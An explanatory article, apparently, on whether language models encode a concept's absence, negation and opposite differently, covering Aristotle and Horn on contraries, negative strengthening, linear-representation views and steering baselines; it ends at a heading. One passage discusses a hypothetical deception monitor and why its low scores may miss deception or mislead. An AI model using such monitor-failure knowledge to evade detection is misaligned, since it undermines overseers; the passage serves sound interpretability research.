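# Do language models encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite?

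## What is the difference between a concept's absence, its negation and its opposite?

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given some text. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out which properties of the text those numbers encode. Much of their work concerns concepts that a text contains, such as that it is in French, that its subject is a woman or that it is about an animal. A text can also lack a concept in several ways that have little in common. Whether language models encode those ways differently is an empirical question, but asking it clearly requires some distinctions that are much older than computers.

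If the concept is "hot", then "The soup is cold" expresses its *opposite*, because cold is at the other end of the same scale. "The soup is lukewarm" is a *neutral case*, because the sentence is still about the soup's temperature but the soup is neither hot nor cold. "The soup is not hot" is a *negation*, because the speaker mentions the concept and denies it. "The committee meets on Tuesday" is a case of *absence*, because temperature does not come up. A second form of absence occurs when the concept does not apply to the subject, as with the number seven, which has no temperature.

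| Text | Case | Does the word "hot" occur? | Is temperature the subject? | Could the soup be hot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup is hot | concept present | yes | yes | yes |
| The soup is cold | opposite | no | yes | no |
| The soup is lukewarm | neutral case | no | yes | no |
| The soup is not hot | negation | yes | yes | no |
| The committee meets on Tuesday | absence (does not come up) | no | no | yes |

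A detector that responded only to the word "hot" would group "not hot" with "hot", while one that responded to subject matter would group the first four sentences together. "Cold" and "lukewarm" have the same entries in all three columns, so they differ only in their place on the scale.

### Contraries and contradictories

In *The Categories*, Aristotle separated four kinds of opposition: correlatives (double and half), contraries (good and bad), a possession and its privation (sight and blindness), and an affirmation and its denial ("he sits" and "he does not sit"). He lists hot and cold among the contraries that have something in between, since many things are neither, though nothing is both at once. Other contraries, such as odd and even, have nothing in between, so a number must be one or the other.

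"The soup is hot" and "the soup is not hot" are contradictories, which means that exactly one of them holds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006), the linguist Laurence Horn explains the difference through two laws. The law of non-contradiction forbids both members of a pair to be true, and it governs contraries and contradictories alike. The law of excluded middle requires one member to be true, and it governs contradictories only. Write H for "the soup is hot" and C for "the soup is cold":

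- contraries: never (H and C), but possibly neither;
- contradictories: never (H and not-H), and always (H or not-H).

C therefore entails not-H, but not-H does not entail C. Someone who learns that the soup is cold knows roughly where it lies on the temperature scale, while someone who learns only that it is not hot can rule out just the hot region.

A statement also has only one contradictory, up to logical equivalence, but it can have many contraries. Horn and the logician Heinrich Wansing credit this point to the philosopher Peter Geach in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015). "The soup is lukewarm" and "the soup is frozen" are both contraries of "the soup is hot". The opposite is the contrary at the far end of the scale. "Not hot" therefore has no particular place on the scale as a matter of logic, and if a model gives it one, there must be some other reason.

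Negation is harder to interpret when the concept does not apply to the subject. Aristotle argues that if Socrates does not exist, "Socrates is ill" and "Socrates is well" are both false, but "Socrates is not ill" is true. By the same reasoning, "seven is not hot" is true as a plain denial. But Aristotle also allowed "not-white" to affirm a negative property, and in that use, as Horn and Wansing note, the number seven is neither white nor not-white. So "not hot" can deny a property or attribute one, and only the denial is true of seven. P. F. Strawson, unlike Aristotle, held that the question of truth does not arise for a sentence about a subject that does not exist, with or without the "not".

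Privation is a narrower kind of lack, the absence of something that would be expected. In Aristotle's sense, blindness is the lack of sight in a creature that by nature should have it by its age, so neither a chair nor a newborn kitten is blind, though neither can see.

### Why people hear "cold" in "not hot"

In conversation, people usually interpret "not hot" more narrowly than its logical meaning. Suppose a guest asks whether the left-hand tap is the hot one and the host answers "no, not hot". The guest reasons that the tap is either hot or cold, that it is not hot, and that it must therefore be cold. Horn and Wansing find the same pattern behind a wide range of strengthened denials, and note that speakers usually leave the first step unspoken. That step is a safe assumption for taps but not for soup, which can be lukewarm.

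Linguists call the effect negative strengthening. The hearer infers the stronger meaning, which isn't part of what the words themselves mean. *Face Management and Negative Strengthening* explains that the speaker can withdraw it without contradiction. Soup, for example, can be "not hot, but not cold either". Sometimes the stronger meaning has become part of a word's own meaning. "Unhappy" looks as if it just means "not happy", but a person can be neither happy nor unhappy, so the two are contraries.

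Strengthening is also asymmetric. "Mary is not happy" suggests that she is sad, while "Mary is not sad" hardly suggests that she is happy. *On the Role of Loopholes in Polite Communication* gives the usual explanation, which is that "sad" is harsh, so a polite speaker says something milder and the hearer infers the harsher meaning. Gotzner, Solt and Benz (2018), in *Scalar Diversity, Negative Strengthening, and Adjectival Semantics*, describe the same asymmetry for "not tall" and "not short", but they warn that counterexamples are easy to find and that it is unclear which member of a pair counts as the positive one. Hot and cold illustrate the difficulty. Diners want their soup hot and their beer cold, so on the politeness account the polite complaint would presumably be "not hot" about the soup and "not cold" about the beer.

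The strengthening stopped short of the opposite, on average, in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 78 people read short phrases made of "really", "not" and an adjective, and used a mouse cursor to rate each phrase on a ten-point scale between two opposites. There were six pairs of opposites, including cold and hot. With negated adjectives, the cursor first drifted towards the adjective itself, about half a second after the adjective appeared, and turned towards its opposite only from about 700 milliseconds. The final ratings for negated phrases were nearer the middle of the scale than those for the plain opposite, and they varied more. This first group received feedback on their answers, which might have taught them where to stop, but a second group of 55 received no feedback on their interpretations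 and showed the same pattern. These averages cover all six pairs, so they don't show where "not hot" in particular falls.

The same team recorded brain activity while people read such phrases, and could still decode the adjective after "not", though less accurately than without it. The team considered four possibilities: negation might leave the representation of the adjective unchanged, weaken it, turn it into that of the opposite, or replace it with some other representation. They concluded that negation weakens it. This result in people doesn't settle which of the four is true of a language model. But if a model's activations for "not hot" lie partway towards "cold", the model has not necessarily misunderstood the phrase, because people's interpretation of it also shifts towards "cold".

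### Concepts with an opposite, and concepts with only a complement

Some concepts, such as hot, have a natural opposite, but many have none. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) defines the two cases separately. A binary contrast is between two values, such as male and female. English has word pairs that differ in this respect and almost no other, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". A binary feature has one value, such as being an animal, and a remainder, which is everything that is not an animal. "Dog" has no counterpart of this kind, because no word matches it in everything except being an animal. The remainder includes oak trees, Tuesdays and the number seven, which have nothing in common except that they are not animals.

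Not every contrast is a pair of opposites, though. Park and colleagues also treat mammal against bird as a binary contrast, but birds are just one of several alternatives to mammals, along with reptiles and fish. Two sets of contrasting examples therefore don't prove that the concept behind them is a scale with two opposite ends.

"Hot" can be contrasted with "cold" or with everything that is not hot. A model might encode either distinction or both.

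### Activations, directions and the tools for studying them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out their arithmetic. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Every layer then adds to that vector twice. An attention block gathers information from the vectors at this position and the earlier ones, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at this position alone:

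- after attention: x′ = x + Attention(x and earlier positions)
- after the feed-forward block: x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

The running sum is the *residual stream*. Researchers usually use *activation* to mean its value at one layer and one token position, which is a list of numbers they treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, so the activation at "not" in "not hot" cannot depend on the "hot" that follows. To see how the negation affects "hot", researchers have to look at "hot" or a later token, where the activation can carry the effect of the "not".

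A *direction* is a vector in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept. Park and colleagues, who deal only with the model's final layer, define it as a vector that, when added to an activation, makes the concept more probable in the output without affecting unrelated concepts. Adding a direction for "animal" must also leave the relative probability of mammals and birds unchanged. The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode concepts as directions, and it has several rival versions.

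To compare two directions u and v, researchers use *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they stand at right angles, and −1 that they point in exactly opposite ways. In a space of thousands of dimensions two random vectors nearly always come out close to 0, so a value near 0 is the unremarkable result.

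The most common way to get a direction is the *difference in means*: average the activations on one set of texts, average them on another, and subtract. Both this direction and the cosine between two vectors depend on the *baseline*, the point from which one measures. In a toy model, each activation has only two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns temperature and the second for its place on the scale from cold to hot. Hot soup is at (4, 1), cold soup at (4, −1), lukewarm soup at (4, 0) and the committee at (0, 0). With lukewarm soup as the baseline, hot and cold have a cosine of −1. With the committee as the baseline, their cosine is 15/17, or about 0.88, because both vectors now mostly reflect that the text is about temperature. The difference in means also changes with the texts being subtracted. Hot minus cold gives (0, 2), hot minus committee gives (4, 1), and the cosine between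 these two supposed directions for "hot" is only 0.24. The toy model assumes a single *signed axis* from cold to hot, but a real model might instead have two *one-sided features*, one for hot and one for cold, each present in some amount or not at all.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a language model's activations. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes on three open models of at most 8 billion parameters to tell whether two words were synonyms, antonyms, a more general and a more specific term, or unrelated. They repeat the standard caution that a probe detects a correlation, so the model may not use the information the probe finds.

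Researchers test for a causal role by intervening while the model runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activation or subtracts it. *Ablation* removes something, such as the activation's component along a unit vector v, which turns the activation x into x − (x · v)v. Subtracting a fixed multiple of v can make that component negative, whereas this kind of ablation sets it to zero.

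A *sparse autoencoder* needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation as a fixed vector plus a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

with nearly all the amounts f at zero for any given text. Diera and Scherp used ready-made dictionaries of this kind, capped their choice at one per cent of 32,768 entries, and picked those that weighed most in their probe for a given relation. They then set the chosen entries to zero in word pairs that had the relation, and inserted them into pairs that had none. They measured the effect on the probe's verdict and not on the text the model would have produced, and they claim no more than that.

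### What a low score would mean

Suppose a developer wants to know when a model is deceiving its users. The developer collects honest and deceptive text, subtracts the mean activation on the honest text from the mean on the deceptive text, and scores every reply along the resulting direction. If the model encodes honesty and deception as two ends of a signed axis, like hot and cold in the toy model, and the developer has chosen a sensible baseline, then a very low score is evidence that the reply is honest. If deception is a one-sided feature, more like being an animal, a low score means only that the monitor found no deception. A soup recipe, which raises no question of honesty, could then score as low as a frank confession. The score for "I am not deceiving you" is even harder to interpret because it also depends on how "not" changes the activations. The developer can't tell which encoding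 the model uses from accuracy on the two training sets, because they contained only honest and deceptive text.

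## What do the competing views of linear representation predict?

The linear representation hypothesis is, broadly, that models encode concepts as directions. The developer with the deception monitor can't conclude from it that the reverse of the direction for deception stands for honesty, partly because researchers use the phrase for several different claims. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025, and found that the claims differ in strength and in what they are about.

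### One name for several claims

Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularized the phrase "linear representation" in 2022, when they proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that this claim has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, every feature that a network uses is a direction, so a single exception refutes it, and researchers have reported several. On the weak reading, only some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute the weak reading, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. Neither reading specifies what the opposite of a feature's direction represents, so a researcher can accept either one and still believe that the opposite of the "hot" direction means cold, or that it means nothing.

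The survey also separates two claims that papers often run together: that a feature can be read from the activations by a linear formula, and that the model uses it to produce its output. For the first claim, Lee and colleagues propose a definition that fixes a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of texts. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and offset c satisfy

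average error of (Wx + c) as an estimate of the feature ≤ ε

over those texts, where x is the activation and ε is the error the researcher will tolerate.

How the researcher defines the feature can decide the result. The survey cites an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguishing black stones from white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but probes distinguishing "my" stones from "yours" were right 99 per cent of the time. For absence and opposition, the choice of texts matters just as much. If the texts are only about hot and cold soup, a signed axis and two one-sided features would both satisfy the definition, as they would with the developer's honest and deceptive text. A researcher who adds unrelated texts, such as one about a committee, also has to decide what value the feature should have for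 them.

### A signed axis

The simplest view that gives the far side a meaning is

x = b + a u + (everything else the activation encodes)

where b is the baseline, u is a direction and a is a single number. Hot soup has a positive a, cold soup a negative one, and the size of a shows how extreme the temperature is.

This arrangement builds in part of the logic of contraries. A number cannot be both positive and negative, so the model cannot represent the same soup as both hot and cold, but it can represent it as neither. Lukewarm soup has an a near zero. So does the committee, since nothing in that text pushes a either way. A signed axis therefore cannot by itself separate the neutral case from absence, and the model has to mark the difference elsewhere, as the toy model did with its separate number for subject matter. (Whether unrelated text really comes out at zero also depends on the baseline.)

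On this view, an activation for "not hot" has only one value of a, even though the phrase's literal meaning doesn't pick out a particular point on the scale. If models interpret denials as stronger than their literal meaning, as people do, that value would be between lukewarm and cold, though the formula doesn't require this.

### A sum of one-sided features

The rival view uses the same sum that a sparse autoencoder computes, but as a claim about the model and not as a tool for studying it:

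x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … with every f at least 0

If a text lacks the concept "hot", for whatever reason, the direction for "hot" has a coefficient of zero. Coldness, if the model encodes it, has its own direction and coefficient. Lukewarm soup might also have its own direction, or it might have a positive coefficient for "temperature" and zero for both "hot" and "cold".

This view suits concepts that have no opposite. Lee and colleagues cite the best-known example, a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased its amount, the model's output shifted towards the topic of the bridge. The bridge has no opposite in the way that hot has cold, so it is hard to see what a negative amount would represent.

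The two views overlap, however. Suppose that the direction for "cold" happens to be exactly the reverse of the direction for "hot". Then

f_hot d_hot + f_cold d_cold = (f_hot − f_cold) d_hot

and the pair of one-sided features is a signed axis under another name. The views differ only if the two directions are not each other's reverse, and in that case they disagree about mixed texts. Consider an activation that has to carry both halves of "the soup is hot and the beer is cold". On a signed axis the two contributions cancel and leave roughly what lukewarm soup would leave. With separate directions both amounts can be positive at once.

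A concept can also have a nonzero score when its amount is zero. Researchers usually score a text by taking the dot product of its activation with the concept's direction. If the directions for "hot" and "cold" have a cosine of 0.5, perhaps because both partly encode temperature, a text about cold soup will get a positive score for "hot" even when the amount of "hot" is zero.

### Contrasting pairs and the causal inner product

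*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), by Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch, gives the most careful mathematical treatment of signed directions. They start from pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen", and consider three meanings of "linear representation": the differences between the members of each pair all lie along one direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, or adding a vector can change it. They show that the three are equivalent at the model's last layer.

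The last layer is special because of how the model chooses its next word. It has a vector λ(x) for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for each word y that could follow, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). For two candidate words this gives

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The right-hand side is a score along a direction. It is positive when "queen" is more probable than "king" and negative when "king" is more probable. A score of zero means only that the two words are equally probable. Each might have a probability of 40 per cent in a sentence that is certainly about a monarch, or one in a million in a sentence about a committee. Unrelated text may also have a nonzero score, because one word may be more common than the other.

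To compare directions for different concepts one needs angles, and the model's behaviour doesn't determine them. Multiply every word's vector by an invertible matrix A, apply the compensating change to the text vectors, and all the probabilities stay the same. Adding one fixed vector to every word's vector changes nothing either, because it raises or lowers all the scores for a given text equally. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore choose the geometry by a principle. Two concepts are *causally separable* if a writer can vary them freely, as one can change the sex of a monarch and the language of the word independently (king, queen, roi, reine). A *causal inner product* is a way of measuring angles in which the directions for causally separable concepts are at right angles. In practice they estimate it by *whitening* the word vectors:

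g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

This shifts the vocabulary's word vectors so that their average is zero, then stretches or squeezes the space until they spread equally in every direction.

Whitening preserves exact opposites but can make near-opposites orthogonal. If v = −u, with both vectors measured from the vocabulary's average, then Av = −Au, where A is the whitening matrix. But the vectors (10, 1) and (−10, 1) are only nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.98. If words in general vary ten times as much along the first axis as along the second, whitening shrinks the first axis to match, giving (1, 1) and (−1, 1), whose cosine is 0. Whether such a pair counts as opposed or unrelated therefore depends on whether one measures it before or after whitening.

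### Concepts without a natural opposite

Park, Choe and Veitch's method needs contrasting pairs, so it doesn't cover concepts like "animal". Park and colleagues extended it to such concepts by giving each concept's direction a length. Their central theorem includes an explicit prediction about absence.

Write ℓ for the direction that stands for "animal". Adding ℓ to the text vector changes the log-odds of one word y₁ against another word y₀ by ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). If ℓ stands for "animal" and nothing else, adding it must not favour cats over dogs, so "cat" and "dog" must have the same score along ℓ. By the same argument it must not favour oaks over Tuesdays, so all the words that are not about animals must share a score as well. Park and colleagues then choose the origin so that this second score is zero:

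- ℓ · g(y) = b, with b > 0, if y is an animal word;
- ℓ · g(y) = 0 if it is not.

The substantive prediction is that every word without the concept has the same score; setting that score to zero is a convention. For "hot", this means that "cold", "lukewarm" and "Tuesday" should score alike, whereas on a signed axis "cold" should score below the other two. This is the clearest disagreement between the views, but it concerns single words that a model might produce next, not sentences it has read.

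Park and colleagues also prove that the direction for a contrast is the difference between the vectors for its two members. Subtracting the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" gives a direction on which hot words score above zero, cold words below zero and everything else at zero. This direction looks exactly like a signed axis, although it consists of two one-sided features. The disagreement is therefore easy to miss, because a researcher who computes only the difference will get a working signed direction under either view.

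For a concept with several values, such as the kinds of animal, Park and colleagues use a *polytope*, the solid shape whose corners are the vectors for the values. In an earlier version of the paper, they proved that the shape is a simplex (a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four) whenever the values exclude one another and the model can give them any probabilities. For example, if the vector for the word "lukewarm" were on the straight line between those for "hot" and "cold", its score for any text would be a weighted average of the other two scores, so "lukewarm" could never be the most probable of the three words. If a model can confidently write "lukewarm", the word's vector must therefore lie off that line, forming the third corner of a triangle. This argument applies only to the output words at the last layer. In an earlier layer, the activation for a text about lukewarm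 soup could still lie halfway between those for texts about hot and cold soup.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For each of 593 groups of nouns, they estimated a vector from 70 per cent of the words and used it to score the rest. They divided each score by the score predicted for words in the group, so they expected 1 for those words and 0 for others. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the word vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored about 0. The estimated vectors therefore capture something the words in a group share.

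The result for random words is weaker evidence about absence. Centring the vocabulary on its average already pushes a random word's score on any direction towards zero, as Park and colleagues note when they justify the step. A random word is also almost always unrelated to the concept rather than opposite to it, so the signed axis also predicts a score of zero.

They also checked how adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" would change the log-odds between words. It raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed those of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. The standard deviation of the second change was 1.22, so individual pairs did shift, but not consistently towards reptiles or mammals. At the last layer, adding a direction changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the text, so this tests how the word vectors are arranged,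 not how the model processes text.

The theorems apply only to the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in a model's middle layers, and that nobody has explained why. One study of concepts such as truthfulness and refusal found probes and steering most effective at layer 15 of 28. Any prediction about the middle layers therefore extends the theory beyond what the theorems cover.

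### The same geometry for nonsense

Park and colleagues' theory also predicts many right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" should be at right angles to the difference between "bird" and "mammal". Critics soon argued that such right angles turn up everywhere. In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Golechha and Nandi (2024) ran the published code on two new word lists. One grouped emotion words under headings such as joy, sadness and anger. The other had five categories of random words, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The random categories produced right angles and polytopes much like those for animals. Words for joy clustered around zero on the direction for sadness, where Golechha and Nandi had expected negative values. A longer version written with Lucius Bushnaq, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*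 (2024), reported the same geometry for random, untrained word vectors.

Their explanation has two parts. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and two random vectors in such a space have a cosine of 0 give or take 1/√2048, or about 0.02. Whitening then pushes word vectors further towards right angles. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi imagine a vocabulary of six letters whose vectors whitening has made exactly perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and call a on its own a "lant". If the vector for "blegg" is the average of those for a, b and c, then

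blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

and the predicted right angle holds exactly for categories that mean nothing. (The post adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which spoils this particular equation, but the average is what Park and colleagues' definition of length requires.) Real vocabularies have far more words than dimensions, so the relation would hold only approximately.

The objection about joy and sadness is weaker than the one about toasters. Joy should score below zero for sadness only if the two share a signed axis. On Park and colleagues' account, joy words lack sadness, so their score should be zero, which is about what Golechha and Nandi found. The critics add that if opposites look perpendicular, a model can't be steered both ways. But Park and colleagues' account also has a direction from sadness to joy, which is the difference between the two vectors. It doesn't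 imply that subtracting sadness alone will produce joy. The near-zero score isn't evidence for the account either, though, since random categories produce the same pattern.

Park replied that the critics had plotted the joy words without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated vectors for both joy and sadness from their word lists, the cosine between the vectors was 0.22, about ten times what chance would give. The two vectors are therefore slightly similar, which Park and colleagues expect for concepts that share a parent, as mammals and birds share "animal". Joy and sadness could still be opposed within the emotions, because both vectors start from the average of the whole vocabulary.

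Park also conceded that the original experiments had too few controls, and a revised paper added some. In one, Park and colleagues replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, and the right angles disappeared. Lee and colleagues consider this control nearly worthless, and the algebra supports them. If "mammal" and the random concept r are roughly perpendicular, then (mammal − r) · r is about −|r|², which is far from zero whatever the model has learned.

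The other control, which shuffles the word vectors, is better. It creates nonsense categories that still nest inside one another, such as {dog, sandwich, running} within a larger random set. These also gave right angles, so nesting alone can produce them. But when Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from an independent 70 per cent of its words, so that the samples no longer nested, the shuffled categories had cosines of around −0.2 while the real ones stayed near zero. Some of the geometry therefore does reflect meaning. Polytopes are poor evidence for any view, because a handful of random points in 2,048 dimensions will almost always be the corners of one.

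### Circles and thresholds

Some features don't fit on one direction of either kind. Joshua Engels and colleagues argue that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, and Lee and colleagues list this among the counterexamples to the strong reading. The evidence comes from middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, both modest in size. A circle needs two directions, u and v:

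x = b + r (cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

For the days, θ advances by a seventh of a turn each day. If r is zero, the activation is at the centre of the circle, which represents the absence of any day. Reversing the vector for January gives July, but reversing the vector for Monday gives a point between Thursday and Friday, which doesn't correspond to any day. The reverse of a vector can therefore be meaningful or meaningless, but in neither case does it represent absence. Temperature need not form a circle, but it could follow some other curve, and then hot and cold would be at different points without being reverses of each other.

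Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, keeps one direction per attribute but adds a threshold. An object with vector v has attribute m if

v · ℓ_m ≥ τ_m

where ℓ_m is the attribute's direction and τ_m its threshold. Geometrically, the threshold is a flat boundary that cuts the space in two, and the attribute holds on one side, which is called a half-space. A concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap. Birds of prey, for example, are among the things that both fly and hunt. Ordering these regions by which contains which gives the mathematical structure called a lattice. To allow for blurred boundaries, Xiong replaces the sharp cut with a probability that rises smoothly as the score passes the threshold.

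On this view a score of zero has no special meaning. If the threshold is 0.5, a text that scores 0.3 lacks the attribute even though its score is positive. Xiong shows that one shift of the whole space can often move all the thresholds to zero at once, but the position of zero is still a choice. Any text that scores below the threshold lacks the attribute, whether it expresses the opposite, is neutral or is about something unrelated. If cold differs from lukewarm, it is because "cold" is an attribute with its own direction and threshold.

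Of all the views, this one comes closest to the logical sense of "not hot", since the far side of the boundary for "hot" is the region where hot does not hold. But Xiong defines only two operations on concepts, intersection (what has the attributes of both) and generalisation (the narrowest concept that covers both), and neither expresses "not". Xiong reports evidence for the lattice from five domains of WordNet, using GPT-4o to supply the attributes and label which objects have them. The direction for an attribute such as "can fly" comes from comparing animals that have it with animals that don't. This tests absence within one subject, and something outside that subject, such as a committee, might fall on either side of the boundary.

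### Predictions for the five cases

The table applies each view to the running example. The entries for Park and colleagues concern words the model might produce at its last layer, and the others concern the activation for a text. "Score" means the dot product with a direction, and f is the amount of a one-sided feature. The entries for "not hot" are the least certain because none of these formulas represents how the word "not" changes the activation.

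| View | Hot | Cold | Lukewarm | Not hot | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed axis | a above 0 | a below 0 | a near 0 | not fixed; between lukewarm and cold if the model strengthens the denial | a near 0 |
| One-sided features | f for "hot" above 0 | f for "hot" is 0; f for "cold" above 0 | f is 0 for both; perhaps an entry of its own | not fixed; f for "hot" may be 0, or stay positive beside an entry for denial | f is 0 for both |
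| Park and colleagues | positive score for "hot" | score of 0 for "hot", positive for "cold" | score of 0 for both | no prediction, as it is not a single word | score of 0 for both |
| Several dimensions | a point on a curve or surface | another point, not necessarily the mirror image of hot | a third point | not fixed | off the curve, for instance at the centre of a circle |
| Lattice (Xiong) | above the threshold for "hot" | below it, and above the threshold for "cold" | below both | below the threshold for "hot", if the model follows the logical meaning | below both, if the boundaries hold outside the subject |

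## Which measurements could tell absence from opposition?

A signed axis and a pair of one-sided features predict different results for cold, lukewarm and unrelated text, so it should be easy to tell which one a model uses by testing all three. The usual experiment can't show this because it compares only two kinds of text, such as hot and cold, and either arrangement would distinguish them.

### Why hot against cold cannot decide

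Suppose two models encode temperature differently. The first uses a signed axis (Geometry A), and the second uses separate one-sided features for hot and cold (Geometry B). Both also encode whether temperature is the topic.

| Text | Geometry A (subject, hot or cold) | Geometry B (subject, hot, cold) |
|---|---|---|
| Hot soup | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Cold soup | (1, −1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Lukewarm soup | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
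| Unrelated text | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A probe trained on hot and cold soup distinguishes them perfectly in both geometries, since subtracting the third number from the second gives a working signed score in Geometry B too. All four texts get the same scores in both geometries, so trying the probe on more kinds of text doesn't help tell the geometries apart. They differ in where lukewarm soup lies relative to the line from cold to hot. It is halfway along the line in Geometry A but off to one side in Geometry B, where the halfway point is (1, ½, ½) and lukewarm soup is at (1, 0, 0).

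The cosine between hot and cold can detect this, but only from a suitable baseline:

| Baseline | Cosine of hot and cold in Geometry A | In Geometry B |
|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm soup | −1 | 0 |
| Unrelated text | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of hot, cold and lukewarm | −1 | −0.8 |
| Midpoint of hot and cold | −1 | −1 |

A cosine of 0 indicates separate features if the baseline is text about lukewarm soup, but a signed axis if the baseline is unrelated text.

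The last row is true of any two vectors. If m is the midpoint of h and c, then

h − m = (h − c)/2 and c − m = −(h − c)/2

so the two always point in exactly opposite ways, even if h is hot soup and c is a committee meeting. Researchers can produce this result by accident, because subtracting the average of a dataset that is half hot and half cold has the same effect. One method in EasySteer, a steering toolkit by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), subtracts each pair's midpoint on purpose and then finds the direction along which the results vary most. That is a reasonable way to find a contrast, but it is no evidence that the two sides are opposites.

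A probe for lukewarm soup is more informative. In Geometry A, no linear probe can separate lukewarm soup from both hot and cold soup, because a threshold has only two sides and lukewarm is in the middle. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy can't exceed two thirds. In Geometry B, the probe can classify every example correctly by adding the "hot" and "cold" numbers, which gives 0 for lukewarm soup and 1 for the others. A three-way probe, which researchers have also trained on truth, gives each class its own score and predicts the class with the highest score. It succeeds in both geometries, so its accuracy can't distinguish between them.

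Lukewarm soup can be a misleading baseline, though, because a model might have a feature for being lukewarm. If that feature is a third number in Geometry A, hot soup is at (1, 1, 0), cold soup at (1, −1, 0) and lukewarm soup at (1, 0, 1). Subtracting the lukewarm position gives (0, 1, −1) for hot and (0, −1, −1) for cold. The cosine between these is 0, so a model with a signed axis appears to have two separate features. The lukewarm feature would also make the lukewarm probe's result misleading.

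A different neutral case, "The soup's temperature is unknown", avoids the problem. It raises the subject and leaves the answer open. If the word "unknown" adds nothing else, this sentence is at the point where temperature is the subject and every other number is zero. Measured from there, the cosine is −1 on the signed axis, with or without a feature for "lukewarm", and 0 in Geometry B. But "unknown" presumably does add something, so a researcher would need several such wordings.

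### What researchers subtract in practice

Published methods differ in what they contrast a concept with. According to EasySteer's instructions, the negative texts should be "either opposite to or independent of the target concept". For "hot", these could be texts about cold things or texts unrelated to temperature, and the two choices give different directions.

*Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) mixes absence and opposition in its negative examples. It defines them as irrelevant to the concept, which corresponds to absence. But for "cycling competition", the researchers asked GPT-4o for paragraphs about other sports events, such as a marathon, which are alternatives within the same subject. For "joyful", they used angry film reviews, which are close to an opposite.

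Other work keeps to one convention. *Dialz* (2025), another steering toolkit, defines a steering vector as the difference between two opposing concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) takes the activation for a word and subtracts the average for 100 unrelated nouns. Either can serve its purpose, but a cosine from one can't be compared with a cosine from the other. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, includes the baseline in the definition, so that the score of an activation h along a unit vector u is

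u · (h − h₀)

where h₀ is the baseline that the researcher declares.

Richer data from the two ends doesn't remove the need for a neutral case. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) represents a concept such as sentiment by many directions, estimated from pooled positive and negative sentences. In two Gemma models, the ten strongest directions in the pooled activations contained at least 95 per cent of the difference between the positive and negative averages (by squared length), compared with about 10 per cent for the ten strongest directions from either end alone. This is a good argument for pooling if the aim is to capture the contrast. But it can't show whether the two ends are reverses of each other, because the difference between their averages always lies in the space that the pooled data span, in both Geometry A and Geometry B.

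The wording of the texts also matters. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared words and answer format, so the direction may encode those differences instead of the concept. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) avoids most of these differences by using pairs that differ in one word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 subjects per concept. But its pairs don't include a neutral text, so they can't distinguish Geometry A from Geometry B.

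### A test for what "not" does

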